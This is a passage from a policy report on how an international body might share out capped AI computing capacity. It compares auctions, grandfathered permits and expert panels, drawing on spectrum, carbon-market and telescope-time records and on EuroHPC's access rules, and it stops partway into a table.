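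Many applications might never come to a vote. A body that received thousands of them would leave most decisions to its staff, so whoever appointed the staff would have a lot of influence over those decisions. MacAskill's draft doesn't list staff appointments among the major decisions, so the United States could probably appoint the staff alone.

The threat to leave matters most for the largest members. Under one state, one vote, the United States would have 8% of the formal power in the twelve-member example, but it could take about three quarters of the chips with it if it left. The other members would have to weigh this before outvoting it. China could similarly threaten not to join. With a quota of 86 and Epoch AI's October 2026 shares, it would have no formal power and therefore little reason to sign.

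## Economic theory and market records: auctions, inherited shares and assignment by officials

An approval body can vote on whether a job is safe enough to run. But if it also caps total computation, there will probably be more safe jobs than room for them. It could share out the capacity in three ways. In an auction, the highest bidders win. Under grandfathering, existing users get free shares in proportion to their past use. Under assignment by officials, applicants make their case and staff choose among them using set criteria, much as panels of scientists choose research grants. Officials who can't rank the applicants, or don't want to, can hold a lottery.

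### A cap of 100 units

Suppose the body issues permits for 100 units of computation a year, and three applicants have safe computing jobs to run. The value of a unit is its worth to the user minus the cost of machines and electricity. For one applicant, a health institute, most of that value is benefit to patients, which brings in no money.

| Applicant | Units wanted | Past use | Value per unit | Budget for permits |
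|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent laboratory | 80 | 80 | $10 million | No practical limit |
| New firm | 50 | 5 | $14 million | $350 million |
| Public health institute | 30 | 15 | $20 million | $60 million |

Total value would be highest, at $1.5 billion, if the institute got 30 units, the firm 50 and the incumbent 20. In an auction where every winner pays the same price, that price is $10 million per unit, the most the incumbent will pay. The firm can then afford 35 units and the institute only 6. The lottery in the table draws applicants in random order and gives each one all the permits it wants until they run out.

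| Method | Incumbent | New firm | Institute | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 59 | 35 | 6 | $1.20 billion |
| Grandfathering, no trading | 80 | 5 | 15 | $1.17 billion |
| Grandfathering, then trading at $10 million | 39 | 40 | 21 | $1.37 billion |
| Officials who favour public benefit | 20 | 50 | 30 | $1.50 billion |
| Officials who favour experience | 80 | 0 | 20 | $1.20 billion |
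| Lottery, on average | 53 | 28 | 18 | $1.30 billion |

A permit costs almost nothing to issue but is worth $10 million because permits are scarce. The 100 permits carry a scarcity profit of $1 billion a year. If the body auctions the permits, it collects all of this profit. Under grandfathering, the incumbent gets $800 million of it, whether it uses its permits or sells them. If officials or a lottery assign the permits, the profit goes to whoever receives them.

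The auction does badly here because the applicant with the most valuable work has the smallest budget. If all three applicants could pay what a unit was worth to them, the auction would reach $1.5 billion. Officials could match that only if they knew what a unit was worth to each applicant, and every applicant has a reason to exaggerate.

### Trading, market power and the rush to build up past use

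In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can trade rights at no cost, the rights end up with whoever will pay most for them, no matter who had them first. The starting allocation then affects only who gets richer. In the example, trading after grandfathering moves 41 units away from the incumbent and adds $200 million of value. Trading does not reach the best result because the institute runs out of money.

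Robert Hahn showed in 1984 that when one company is big enough to move the price of permits, trading reaches the most efficient result only if that company starts with exactly the permits it would hold in a competitive market. If it starts with more, it sells too few in order to keep the price up, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few in order to keep the price down.

The incumbent in the example starts with too many permits. The firm and the institute will spend their combined $410 million whether a permit costs $10 million or $14 million. By charging $14 million, the incumbent sells 29 permits instead of 41, earns the same amount and keeps 12 more permits. Total value falls from $1.37 billion to $1.31 billion. Five developers use over a third of the world's AI compute, so a real permit market might well have this problem.

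Grandfathering also gives companies a reason to waste computation before the cap starts, if they know that shares will depend on this year's use. If the new firm uses one extra unit, its share rises from 5 in 100 to 6 in 101, which gives it about 0.94 more permits a year. At $10 million each, those permits are worth $47 million over five years, so the extra computation could pay for itself even if its results were useless. The incumbent would gain only about $10 million from an extra unit, because it already holds most of the shares that the unit would dilute.

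The usual solution is to count only years before anyone expected a cap. This would be awkward for AI compute because, at 3.3-fold annual growth, the world's capacity three years ago was about 3% of today's, and some of the largest current users had hardly started.

### Radio spectrum: hearings, lotteries, then auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has used all of these methods except grandfathering to assign radio frequencies, so its record is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Until 1982 it held hearings to decide which applicant would use a frequency best. The auction theorist Paul Milgrom, quoted in Penn State's *FCC Spectrum Auction Data*, describes "lawyers and lobbyists arguing that their plans and clients were most deserving". The agency assigned the first thirty cellular markets this way, then switched to lotteries for the rest. Thousands of people applied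 because winners could resell their licences. The FCC noted in 2001 that four rural markets still had no licence because the lottery winner had turned out to be ineligible.

Congress authorised auctions of spectrum licences in 1993, and the FCC held its first in 1994. In a 1997 report to Congress, the agency put the average time from application to award at 720 days for hearings, 412 for lotteries and 233 for auctions, according to RCR Wireless' *SPECTRUM AUCTIONS WORK, FCC TELLS CONGRESS IN 42-PAGE REPORT*. The FCC was judging its own policy, but the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also found auctions quicker and cheaper. It found that they had little or no negative effect on consumer prices, network building or competition, though the effect on small businesses was less clear.

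The public also got the scarcity profit. The Congressional Budget Office expected the sales authorised in 1993 to raise $27 billion, far more than almost anyone had forecast. Officials had been ready to give some of this away. At the hearing recorded in *FCC Implementation of Spectrum Auctions* (1994), a legislator recalled that a few companies had stood to receive licences worth at least $500 million, and perhaps over $2 billion, under a scheme to reward innovators. By then, the FCC had decided to charge them 90% of the market value.

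Auctions have not stopped large companies from dominating. In June 2026 the FCC sold spectrum licences for $3.57 billion. Verizon bid $3.16 billion of that, or 89%, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T together won 194 of the 200 licences.

A hospital's training run might take nine days, so waiting even 233 days for an award would be far too long. An approval body would have to auction general permits in advance, perhaps every few weeks, and let holders decide which of their approved jobs to run. Officials assigning capacity job by job would find it harder to keep up.

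### Free shares in carbon, airports and refrigerants

The EU launched its carbon market in 2005 and gave power companies nearly all their permits free. They still raised electricity prices, because burning coal meant using up a permit they could have sold. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch generators passed on between 60% and 100% of the permits' value to customers. Most generators have had to buy their permits since 2013. Heavy industry continued to receive free permits, and the consultancy CE Delft estimated that it made windfall profits of about €24 billion between 2008 and 2014. An AI company with free compute permits could raise its prices in the same way.

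Governments also issued too many permits at first, and the price fell from about €30 a tonne in April 2006 to almost nothing in 2007. Christoph (2026) points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that regulators later tightened the cap, and covered emissions have now fallen by roughly 47%. Free permits therefore mostly changed who paid for the cap and didn't stop it from working.

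Airport slots show what happens to inherited shares over decades. At crowded European airports, an airline normally keeps a take-off or landing slot if it used the slot at least 80% of the time in the previous season. British Airways still holds about half the slots at Heathrow, and in 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for a single pair. The 80% rule is meant to prevent hoarding, but it can encourage waste. Lufthansa said it would fly 18,000 unnecessary flights in the winter of 2021–22 to protect its slots, even though the EU had temporarily lowered the requirement to 50%. A similar rule for compute would encourage pointless training runs. The body would do better to buy back or resell unused permits without reducing the holder's future share.

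The Montreal Protocol offers the clearest case of companies rushing to raise output before quotas are set. When the United States first limited ozone-depleting chemicals, it gave existing manufacturers production rights based on their 1986 output. Regulators expected the manufacturers to make billions of dollars in profit, and Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound for the most common ones. In 2016 governments extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the refrigerants that had replaced those chemicals. China's baseline would be its use and output in 2020 to 2022, so Chinese companies had years of notice. During the baseline years they expanded and sold HFCs at or below cost to win larger quotas later. The United States avoided this by basing quotas on company records from 2011 to 2019, before Congress passed its HFC law in 2020.

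China's HFC quotas began in 2024, and companies' shares have hardly moved since. When officials adjusted the 2026 quotas that September, each company's total changed little, according to the broker Huatai Securities in 第一财经's *华泰证券：看好HFCs产业链保持较高景气* (2026). The broker welcomed the fact that prices stayed high despite weak demand, and credited orderly supply, though high prices might be unwelcome to people buying air conditioners. The cap has held. China plans to keep its 2027 production quota at least 380 million tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> equivalent below its treaty limit, according to 张 (2026) in *生态环境部：“十五五”时期将严格落实氢氟碳化物总量控制和配额许可管理*.

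### Proposals for compute permits

Christoph proposes a cap on computation for high-stakes training, with permits that developers can trade. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so that developers with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Auction revenue could pay for auditing and testing in poorer countries.

The multiplier rewards safety, but it also gives officials back the discretion that an auction is meant to avoid. At $10 million a permit, raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.5 on a 20-unit job would cost the developer an extra $100 million. A biased evaluator could do a lot of damage without refusing any applications, so developers would need a way to appeal their scores.

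Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would leave training alone and issue free, tradable allowances for inference. They reject equal shares because these would force a company with hundreds of millions of users to turn some away. Each company would instead receive

A = O × B × C,

where O is its recent amount of computation, B is a benchmark for energy per operation, and C is an adjustment the regulator can use to help or punish a company. Efficient companies would have allowances left over to sell.

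In their model, a company's best amount of computation is (k/a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup> without the scheme and (k/(a+b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup> with it, where a is the cost per operation, b is the price of an allowance, and k describes how quickly extra computation stops being useful. If k is 1 and an allowance costs as much as an operation, the best amount falls by 29%. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the formula, which fits Coase's point that free allowances make a company richer but don't change how much computation it should use.

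But the formula for handing out allowances undermines this. Companies that compute more now would get more free allowances later, which would give them the same reason to rush as under grandfathering. The formula also sets no fixed limit on the total. The scheme might save energy, but it wouldn't suit a body that needs a firm cap for safety.

The most ambitious scheme is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Countries would limit the growth of compute and robots and issue tradable permits for them. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes an American cap for 2032 of 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 290 times the world's current total, and robot permits at around $200,000 each. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the proceeds would fund a dividend for citizens. Consumer chips might need permits too if their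 production were heading towards twice its current level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

According to the review, the split of robots between the United States and China will probably be the hardest part to negotiate. China has more robots and would want caps based on existing numbers, while a per-person limit would suit the United States better. For chips, the two countries would presumably take the opposite positions, because sharing by existing stock would give the United States about 88% of their combined compute, while sharing by population would give China about 80%. The United States tried to impose national chip caps on other countries in a 2025 rule, but such caps don't settle who gets the permits inside each country either.

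*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Human work and AI software then earn a shrinking share of income, and nearly all of it goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. If the model is right, giving free permits to today's chip owners would be one of the largest transfers of wealth in history.

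Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that ordinary compute already has a market price and that three exchanges had announced compute derivatives by mid-2026. These contracts would help buyers insure against price changes and might help a body judge whether bids for permits were reasonable.

### Where the comparison breaks

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so regulators can let companies trade permits without asking what the buyer makes. The danger from compute depends on how it is used, so moving a permit from a hospital to a weapons laboratory increases the danger even though total compute stays the same. Every buyer would therefore need safety approval for its job as well as a permit. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a mechanism for issuing compute licences to AI agents, excludes catastrophic harm for this reason, calling a market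 "inappropriate" there.

Companies may also buy permits to keep them from rivals. In the example, a unit is worth $14 million to the new firm and $10 million to the incumbent. If keeping the unit from the new firm protected more than $4 million of the incumbent's existing profits, the incumbent would outbid it, and the unit would go to the less productive user. Spectrum auctions have the same problem, but a phone company that loses one can often build more masts to make better use of the frequencies it already has. A developer that couldn't get enough compute for a competitive model might have to leave the market.

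Governments are an even bigger difficulty because they may want compute for military reasons and can pay almost anything. If a defence ministry joins the auction and will pay any price for 80 units, the price rises to $14 million, the incumbent gets nothing, the firm gets about 16 units and the institute gets 4. The ministry's bid mostly reflects its fear of other countries, whereas high bids usually indicate that a resource will be useful to customers. Rival ministries might then bid against each other. Keeping military work out of the auction would protect the other applicants, but the states that own most of the chips might not accept a separate limit on military work.

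### Helping poorer bidders

An approval body could keep the auction but adjust it. The table shows four adjustments to the original example, with the purchase limit applying to all bidders.

| Adjustment | Incumbent | New firm | Institute | Total value | Money left for the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 35 | 6 | $1.20 billion | $1,000 million |
| 35% discount for the institute | 56 | 35 | 9 | $1.23 billion | $968 million |
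| Limit of 40 units per bidder | 40 | 40 | 20 | $1.36 billion | $300 million |
| 30 free units reserved for public bodies | 35 | 35 | 30 | $1.44 billion | $700 million |
| Grant of $240 million to the institute | 35 | 35 | 30 | $1.44 billion | $760 million |

The discount, which equals the largest one in an FCC sale of 700 MHz frequencies, barely helps because the institute is so much poorer than the incumbent. The limit works better but cuts the price to $3 million, so most of the scarcity profit goes to the bidders. Reserving units or giving the institute money works best, as long as the institute values the computation as highly as the example assumes.

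The FCC has had mixed results with such measures. In its early auctions, 484 of 608 winners were small firms or others the law meant to help, according to RCR Wireless. But some bidders for licences reserved for small firms promised far more than they could pay in instalments. The largest, NextWave, went bankrupt in 1998 and tied up its licences in court for years. According to eWEEK, the FCC reserved 170 of 422 licences in a later auction for companies with revenues below $125 million, but many small companies still felt shut out because it read its own rules so loosely. In the June 2026 auction, discounts came to $541,250, about 0.015% of total bids, according to the FCC's *Auction 113*.

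Large companies can also use small ones to claim discounts meant for small businesses. In an auction that began in 2014, two bidders backed by the satellite company DISH claimed $3.3 billion in such discounts. The FCC refused them because it decided that DISH controlled both bidders, and the bidders defaulted on many of their licences. According to Telecompetitor's *FCC's AWS-3 spectrum auction*, the frequencies in the 2026 sale came from defaults and withdrawn bids in that auction, so they had sat unused for over a decade.

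A compute auction would be easy to abuse in the same way. A developer could fund a friendly "public institute" to claim reserved units, or split its purchases among cloud companies to get around a limit. The body would have to investigate who controlled each bidder and who would use the finished model. Officials would then decide who deserved the reserved units, and applicants would again have a reason to lobby them.

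## Experiments and statistics: how reliable expert review panels are

Officials who assign compute will need experts to judge the applications. Observatories, particle accelerators and supercomputing centres have long rationed machine time this way. Some observatories have kept every grade, so researchers can check how consistent the reviewers were. Panels agree moderately well about the best and worst applications, but only a little better than chance about those in between.

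### One round at the Webb telescope

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) allocates about 8,000 hours a year on the James Webb Space Telescope. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) describes one round. STScI published the call on August 1, 2025 and received 2,930 proposals by the October 15 deadline. It disqualified 75 for breaking rules, such as the page limit or the ban on identifying applicants.

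Requests for 20 hours or less went to 322 reviewers, who graded them without meeting. Requests for between 20 and 130 hours went to 18 panels. Panel members first graded alone, then met in February 2026 to discuss about the top third and grade them again. Two executive committees handled the largest requests. Each panel had a budget of hours proportional to the hours its applicants requested, and ranked proposals until their combined requests reached twice that budget.

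STScI's director, who makes the final selection, received the rankings on March 5, and applicants heard the results on March 13. Staff then did a technical review to check whether any winning proposals duplicated earlier observations or could be carried out better. The new observing year began on July 1.

Other observatories do the technical check while the panels are grading, according to De Becker's *How to access astronomical observation facilities?* (2026). Some also sort accepted projects into priority classes. Class A projects are almost certain to run, while class C projects fill gaps in the schedule. An approval body could similarly fill idle chip time with low-priority workloads.

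Observatory directors usually reserve some telescope time for requests that can't wait for the next review round. At ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, a committee of eight advises on these requests and the director decides. A similar reserve of compute could help a hospital during an epidemic, but whoever controlled it could also easily use it to do favours.

Astronomers requested 99,782 hours on Webb in that round and got 8,009. In the next round, they requested 138,460 hours, 18 times the 7,700 on offer, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. Supercomputer time is easier to get. INCITE, which allocates 60% of the time on the US Department of Energy's largest research machines, accepted 75 of 143 proposals for 2026, according to OLCF (2026), the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For 2020, applicants requested more than three times the hours that INCITE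 planned to award, according to Berkeley Lab.

De Becker estimates that 80–90% of telescope proposals are good or very good. He warns that with so many to turn down, some reviewers look for reasons to reject a proposal rather than support it. Reviewers of compute jobs would face the same pressure whenever chips were short, and a vague safety concern would be a convenient reason to reject a job.

### Would another panel agree?

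The European Southern Observatory (ESO) runs large telescopes in Chile. *Peer-review under review* (Patat, 2018) analysed about 15,000 proposals to ESO and the 140,000 grades that reviewers gave them before their six-member panels met. When one reviewer put a proposal in the top quarter, another member of the same panel agreed 34% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The second reviewer put it in the bottom quarter about 18% of the time.

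No two ESO panels had judged the same proposals, so Patat split six-person panels into halves and compared the halves. They agreed on 43% of the top quarter and 46% of the bottom quarter, but on only about 30% of each middle quarter. To estimate agreement between larger panels, he built a model in which every proposal has a true grade and every reviewer adds a random error. The model fitted the real grades best when the errors were spread 1.7 times as widely as the true grades. Averaging the grades of n reviewers divides the spread of the error by √n, so six reviewers reduce it to about 0.7 times the spread of the true grades, and it would take 24 reviewers to halve that.

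| Reviewers on each panel | Agreement on the top quarter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 6 | 55% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 100 | 86% |

In Patat's model, a six-member panel places a proposal from the true top quarter in the top quarter 64% of the time. It places a proposal from the true bottom quarter there only 1% of the time. Patat accepts that the idea of a true grade is debatable, since a proposal's value depends partly on what else astronomers are doing. But his model reproduces the result of a real experiment in another field.

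That experiment took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submitted papers to two separate committees, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). According to Patat, each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, each would have rejected 77.5% of them. The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 75%.

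The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, again with 10% of submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and that a second run of the process would change about half the list of accepted papers. The first figure is much lower because it is a percentage of all the papers in the experiment, including those that both committees rejected.

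Safety reviewers could look reliable just because dangerous jobs are rare. If 95% of jobs are harmless, two panels that approve everything will always agree and will be right 95% of the time, but they will miss every harmful job. The approving body could test its reviewers properly by adding invented applications with known dangers to the real ones.

Reviewers agree more after discussing proposals. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, looked at pairs of proposals that the same two reviewers had both judged. Before panel discussions, the reviewers put a pair in the same order about 56% of the time (chance would give 50%). Afterwards, they did so 63–71% of the time. Some of that increase may come from members following a persuasive colleague, in which case a second panel might have agreed just as strongly on a different order.

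If the two inspectors in the 2025 draft agreement each independently refused a fifth of harmless jobs, both would approve 64% of them. Grades from pairs of ESO reviewers had an average correlation of only 0.22. With the same correlation between the inspectors' decisions, about 68% of harmless jobs would pass, so treating the inspectors as independent is a fair approximation unless their governments tell them how to decide.

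### Hiding the applicants' names

Reviewers may favour people they have heard of, or people like themselves. *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014) found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate in all 11 Hubble telescope rounds it examined. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019) gives the rates as 23% for men and 19% for women. In 2018 the Space Telescope Science Institute, which selects Hubble's observations, began hiding applicants' and reviewers' names from each other. Women then had a slightly higher success rate than men, at 8.7% against 8.0%.

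That difference is about one award in every 140 applications, so it could easily be due to chance. Men were ahead again in the rounds of 2019 to 2021, according to *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a study of applications to the XMM-Newton X-ray telescope. It found that the gap between men and women at XMM-Newton was comparable to the one that remained at Hubble after names were hidden, and that there was no strong case for hiding names at XMM-Newton. It also reports that the success rate of early-career scientists at Hubble rose from about 5% to about 30% after the change. Those figures are hard to reconcile with overall success rates of 8% to 25% in nearby years, and may instead be early-career scientists' share of the awards.

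ALMA provides better evidence of a bias towards well-known names. Proposals from astronomers who had led one in every round used to rank above average. In 2019 ALMA shuffled the list of team members so that reviewers couldn't tell who led each proposal, and in 2021 it hid the names altogether. *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (Carpenter et al., 2022) found that experience made less difference after these changes and concluded that the leader's prominence had probably influenced reviewers. The most experienced applicants' advantage has remained smaller since.

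Hiding applicants' names did not remove the differences between regions. Applicants from Europe and North America still rank above average, and those from Chile and East Asia below it, although East Asian applicants have been catching up since 2022. Inexperience doesn't explain the gap, because *Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Rankings* (2019) found it among both the most and the least experienced applicants. The rankings alone don't show whether reviewers are guessing where a proposal comes from or the proposals themselves differ, for example in the quality of their English.

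An approval body could hide applicants' names when it ranks ordinary jobs, such as training a bacterial genome model on 512 chips, because hundreds of university groups might want to run one. Only a few organisations could want 32,000 chips, so reviewers would guess who was asking. The applicant's identity also matters in safety review, because the danger depends partly on who will hold the finished model. The body could have one group judge the computation without names and another check the applicant, and record the two results separately. A refused applicant could then find out which check it failed.

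STScI already separates politics from merit in this way. US law restricts NASA's dealings with China. According to a notice reproduced by Cowing (2026), in *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals Policy Update [China]*, the Webb committee will review proposals from teams based only in China, or only in China and the United States, and can give these teams telescope time, but they can't receive funding. This restriction is much milder than CERN's break with Russia, and applicants know about it before they apply.

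### Letting applicants judge one another

ALMA also changed who reviews proposals. By 2019 it needed 158 panel members to read around 100 proposals each. *Telescope Time Without Tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) had suggested having applicants review each other's proposals, and ALMA adopted this "distributed review" for most proposals in 2021. Each team now names a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals. If the reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. About 1,100 people took part in 2025.

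Carpenter and Corvillón compared ALMA's panel reviews with its reviews by applicants, using more than 20,000 proposals. The broad patterns in the rankings hardly changed, and applicants agreed with one another about as often as panel members had before their discussions. About 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from their ten reviewers, compared with 17% in a simulation based on the grades panels gave after discussion. Reviewers rated 10% of one another's written comments as low quality, and rated students' comments as highly as those of senior scientists. ALMA began hiding names when it dropped most of its panels, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two changes.

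Distributed review would be an inexpensive way to assess thousands of compute applications, but it relies on reviewers having little to gain from biased reviews. An astronomer who unfairly marks down ten proposals out of 1,600 barely improves their own chances. If the five largest AI developers reviewed one another's applications, each could profit greatly from the refusal of a competitor's application and would also get to read that competitor's plans.

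### Reserving time for each region

ALMA divides observing time among the regions that paid for it, and Chile gets a share as the host country. Under the panel system, ALMA chose reviewers from each region in roughly the same proportions. It also adjusted how many weak proposals it dropped before the panels met, so that each region still had requests for at least twice its available time. The table combines the regional shares with 2022 demand, as given in Allegro's *Time requested by Cycle*.

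| Region | Share of time | Hours requested per hour available | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33.75% | 7.6 | 13% |
| North America | 33.75% | 6.2 | 16% |
| East Asia | 22.5% | 5.8 | 17% |
| Chile | 10% | 3.7 | 27% |

If all proposals were the same length, one that ranked a fifth of the way down the Chilean list would get time, and one at the same point on the European list would not. The difference in merit would be larger than these positions suggest, because reviewers rank Chilean proposals lower on average. Competition among Europeans has since increased, with requests reaching a record 10.2 times the available hours in 2026, according to ESO's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026). Dividing time by region sacrifices some scientific quality to keep the partners willing to pay, though merit still decides who wins within each region.

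Reserved shares could also persuade states to join a compute pool when they would have little voting power in it. But if shares followed the number of chips each state contributed, American applicants would get about 72% of the computing time. A host's share like Chile's could reward countries that provide land and electricity for data centres. The body would need to decide which jobs were safe before it applied any regional shares. Otherwise, a region with few applicants might push through a risky job to avoid wasting its hours.

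### Drawing lots for the close calls

If panels can't reliably rank the applications in the middle, a lottery could choose among them with less effort. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes how one funder can do this. Statisticians estimate each proposal's rank, with a range showing how uncertain the estimate is, and draw a line where the money runs out. Proposals whose range is entirely above the line are funded, those entirely below it are not, and those whose range crosses it enter the lottery.

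Suppose a compute body has 100 safe jobs of equal size and room for 25. It might accept 15 outright, refuse 60, and choose ten of the remaining 25 by lottery, giving each of those a 40% chance. A tiny difference in score could still move a job from no chance to 40%. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a lottery in which the chance of winning rises gradually with the score.

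Funders in New Zealand, Switzerland, Austria, Germany and Britain have used partial lotteries, and several cited saving reviewers' time as a reason. Supporters also hope that lotteries will help unconventional research and limit favouritism. The British Academy extended its trial in 2025 after both applicants and winners became more diverse, according to the references in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The more diverse applicant pool could explain much of the increase in diversity among winners.

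For compute, a lottery makes sense only among jobs that have already passed the safety review. Applicants would gain less from lobbying over close calls, though officials would still have some power because they choose which jobs enter the draw. The body would also have to stop applicants from splitting one job into many to get more tickets. STScI already disqualifies near-identical proposals, and it warned astronomers who use generative AI that submitting more proposals doesn't improve their chances.

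### Judging danger among rivals

A refusal usually delays an astronomer by about a year. An applicant whom STScI turned down in March 2026 could reapply that autumn, get a decision in March 2027 and start observing that July (STScI 2026). An AI developer delayed by a year might never catch up with its competitors, and the leading training run could cost billions of dollars by 2028. The developer would have far more reason than an astronomer to mislead reviewers or offer them jobs. Many of the people best qualified to review its work would work for AI companies or own shares in them. Astronomers also have less opportunity to cheat, because observatory staff carry out the observations.

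Reviewers would probably disagree about borderline dangers at least as often as they do about merit, since they have had less practice judging danger. This makes repeat applications a problem. An astronomer who keeps resubmitting a mediocre proposal until a generous panel accepts it wastes some telescope time. But if each panel has a 5% chance of missing the danger in a job, a developer that can try ten panels has about a 40% chance of getting the job approved. The body should therefore show each new panel the earlier refusals, even though this would make an unfair refusal harder to overturn.

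Disagreement among reviewers also makes favouritism hard to detect. If an approval body refused 20% of harmless jobs from one country and 30% from another, an auditor would need about 290 harmless applications from each to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. ALMA receives enough proposals for this analysis. A body that reviewed only the largest training runs, as Belfield proposes, might get a handful of applications a year, so an auditor would have to look for bias in the written reasons for each decision.

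## Records of public computing programmes: who gets access

Several governments already allocate AI computing time and publish some of their allocation records. The closest thing to a pool run by many states is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the European Union and more than 30 countries buy supercomputers together. EuroHPC controls only its own machines, so it can't stop anyone from computing elsewhere. But it has had to settle many of the questions an approval body would face, such as how members vote and who gets access without waiting their turn.

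### EuroHPC's money and votes

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU put up to €4.1 billion into the programme and requires the participating countries together to at least match that. The original 2021 regulation, on EUR-Lex, lets the EU pay up to half the cost of the largest machines and take the same share of their computing time. For mid-range machines, the EU's share is at most 35%. The host country, or the group of countries that paid for the machine, gets the remaining time and distributes it. EuroHPC's reviewers therefore control no more than half the time on any of these machines, and a researcher they turn down may still get time through a national competition.

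A country that wins a large or mid-range machine must wait at least five years before competing for the next generation, which helps spread the machines around Europe.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds half the votes on EuroHPC's Governing Board and must cast them as a block. The table shows how the countries share the other half.

| Decision | How countries share their half | What a decision needs besides the Commission |
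|---|---|---|
| Access rules for supercomputers | Equally | Half of the countries |
| Choice of supercomputer hosts and gigafactory operators; access rules for gigafactories | EU countries only | 55% of EU countries, with 65% of their people |
| Buying a particular supercomputer; public oversight of a particular gigafactory | By how much each has paid towards it | Half of the countries' votes |

Nothing passes without the Commission, but it can't pass anything alone. Companies can send observers but have no votes.

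Where countries' votes are weighted by what they pay, the country that pays most can leave its partners with no influence. If Germany paid 60% of the countries' contribution to a gigafactory and Poland paid 40%, the Commission and Germany could decide everything, and Poland's vote would never change the outcome. Non-EU members have also lost influence. Norway and Türkiye have the same vote as Germany on who may use the EU's share of the supercomputers, but no vote on who may use its share of the gigafactories.

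### Applying for time on a supercomputer

Anyone established in an EU country, or in a country associated with the EU's research programmes, can apply. Applicants from elsewhere need a special decision by the Governing Board. IT4Innovations, the Czech supercomputing centre, lists about eight routes for 2026, including small allocations for testing software. These are the main routes for larger work.

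| Route | Intended users | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Start-ups, small firms and beginners | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Start-ups and small firms with some experience | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Start-ups and small firms with bigger AI projects | Two deadlines a month |
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and companies | About 1 month |
| Regular | Researchers and companies | About 4 months |
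| Extreme Scale | Projects that need a very large amount of computing | About 6 months |

The fastest routes involve little judgement about merit. Staff handle Fast Lane requests in the order they arrive, and each can be for up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. On H100s, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, that is about 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Under their draft agreement, a training run one-eighteenth that size would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. EuroHPC can be quick partly because its staff only give away machine time and don't have to certify that the finished model will be harmless.

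The tumour model the Brazilian hospitals wanted to train would take about 14,000 GPU-hours. A European start-up could get permission to train it within a week. A public hospital in Spain would probably have to apply through AI for Science and wait about a month. The Brazilian hospitals would need the Governing Board to make an exception, because Brazil isn't associated with the EU's research programmes.

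Experts judge bigger requests on scientific excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality and efficiency of the work. EuroHPC JU also tells applicants to test beforehand how well their software runs on the machine they want. This is useful because a badly written program can waste thousands of hours of computing time, but it favours groups that already have access to a similar machine. Partly for this reason, EuroHPC JU offers small test allocations, which it awards first come, first served within a monthly quota.

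EuroHPC can reserve up to 30% of its share of computing time for industrial AI projects, and start-ups and other small firms use this time free of charge. They are also exempt from the open-science rules that require most other users to share what they learn. Companies that want time for ordinary commercial work must pay market prices, and under the 2021 rules they can together use no more than 20% of the EU's time on each machine.

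Some applicants don't have to compete. Start-ups that have won funding from the European Innovation Council for the same kind of work can pass without further evaluation and get priority. EuroHPC's Governing Board can write separate rules for projects it considers strategic. If the EU asks, EuroHPC's director must grant direct access for emergencies or for cases the EU considers essential to its security and defence.

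Those defence cases were already an exception in 2021, when the regulation required the supercomputers to "focus on civilian applications". The wording in force since January 2026 omits that phrase, and the programme's aims now include meeting "security-use needs". A country that joins an AI pool expecting it to do civilian work should want that restriction in the founding treaty, where other members couldn't remove it without its consent.

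### Who has received the time

By December 2025, EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects (EuroHPC JU, 2025). A node is one of the linked computers inside a supercomputer, and often contains several AI chips. Figures that EuroHPC JU presented in November 2024 show that the largest projects dominated.

| Route | Projects | Node-hours | Share of node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
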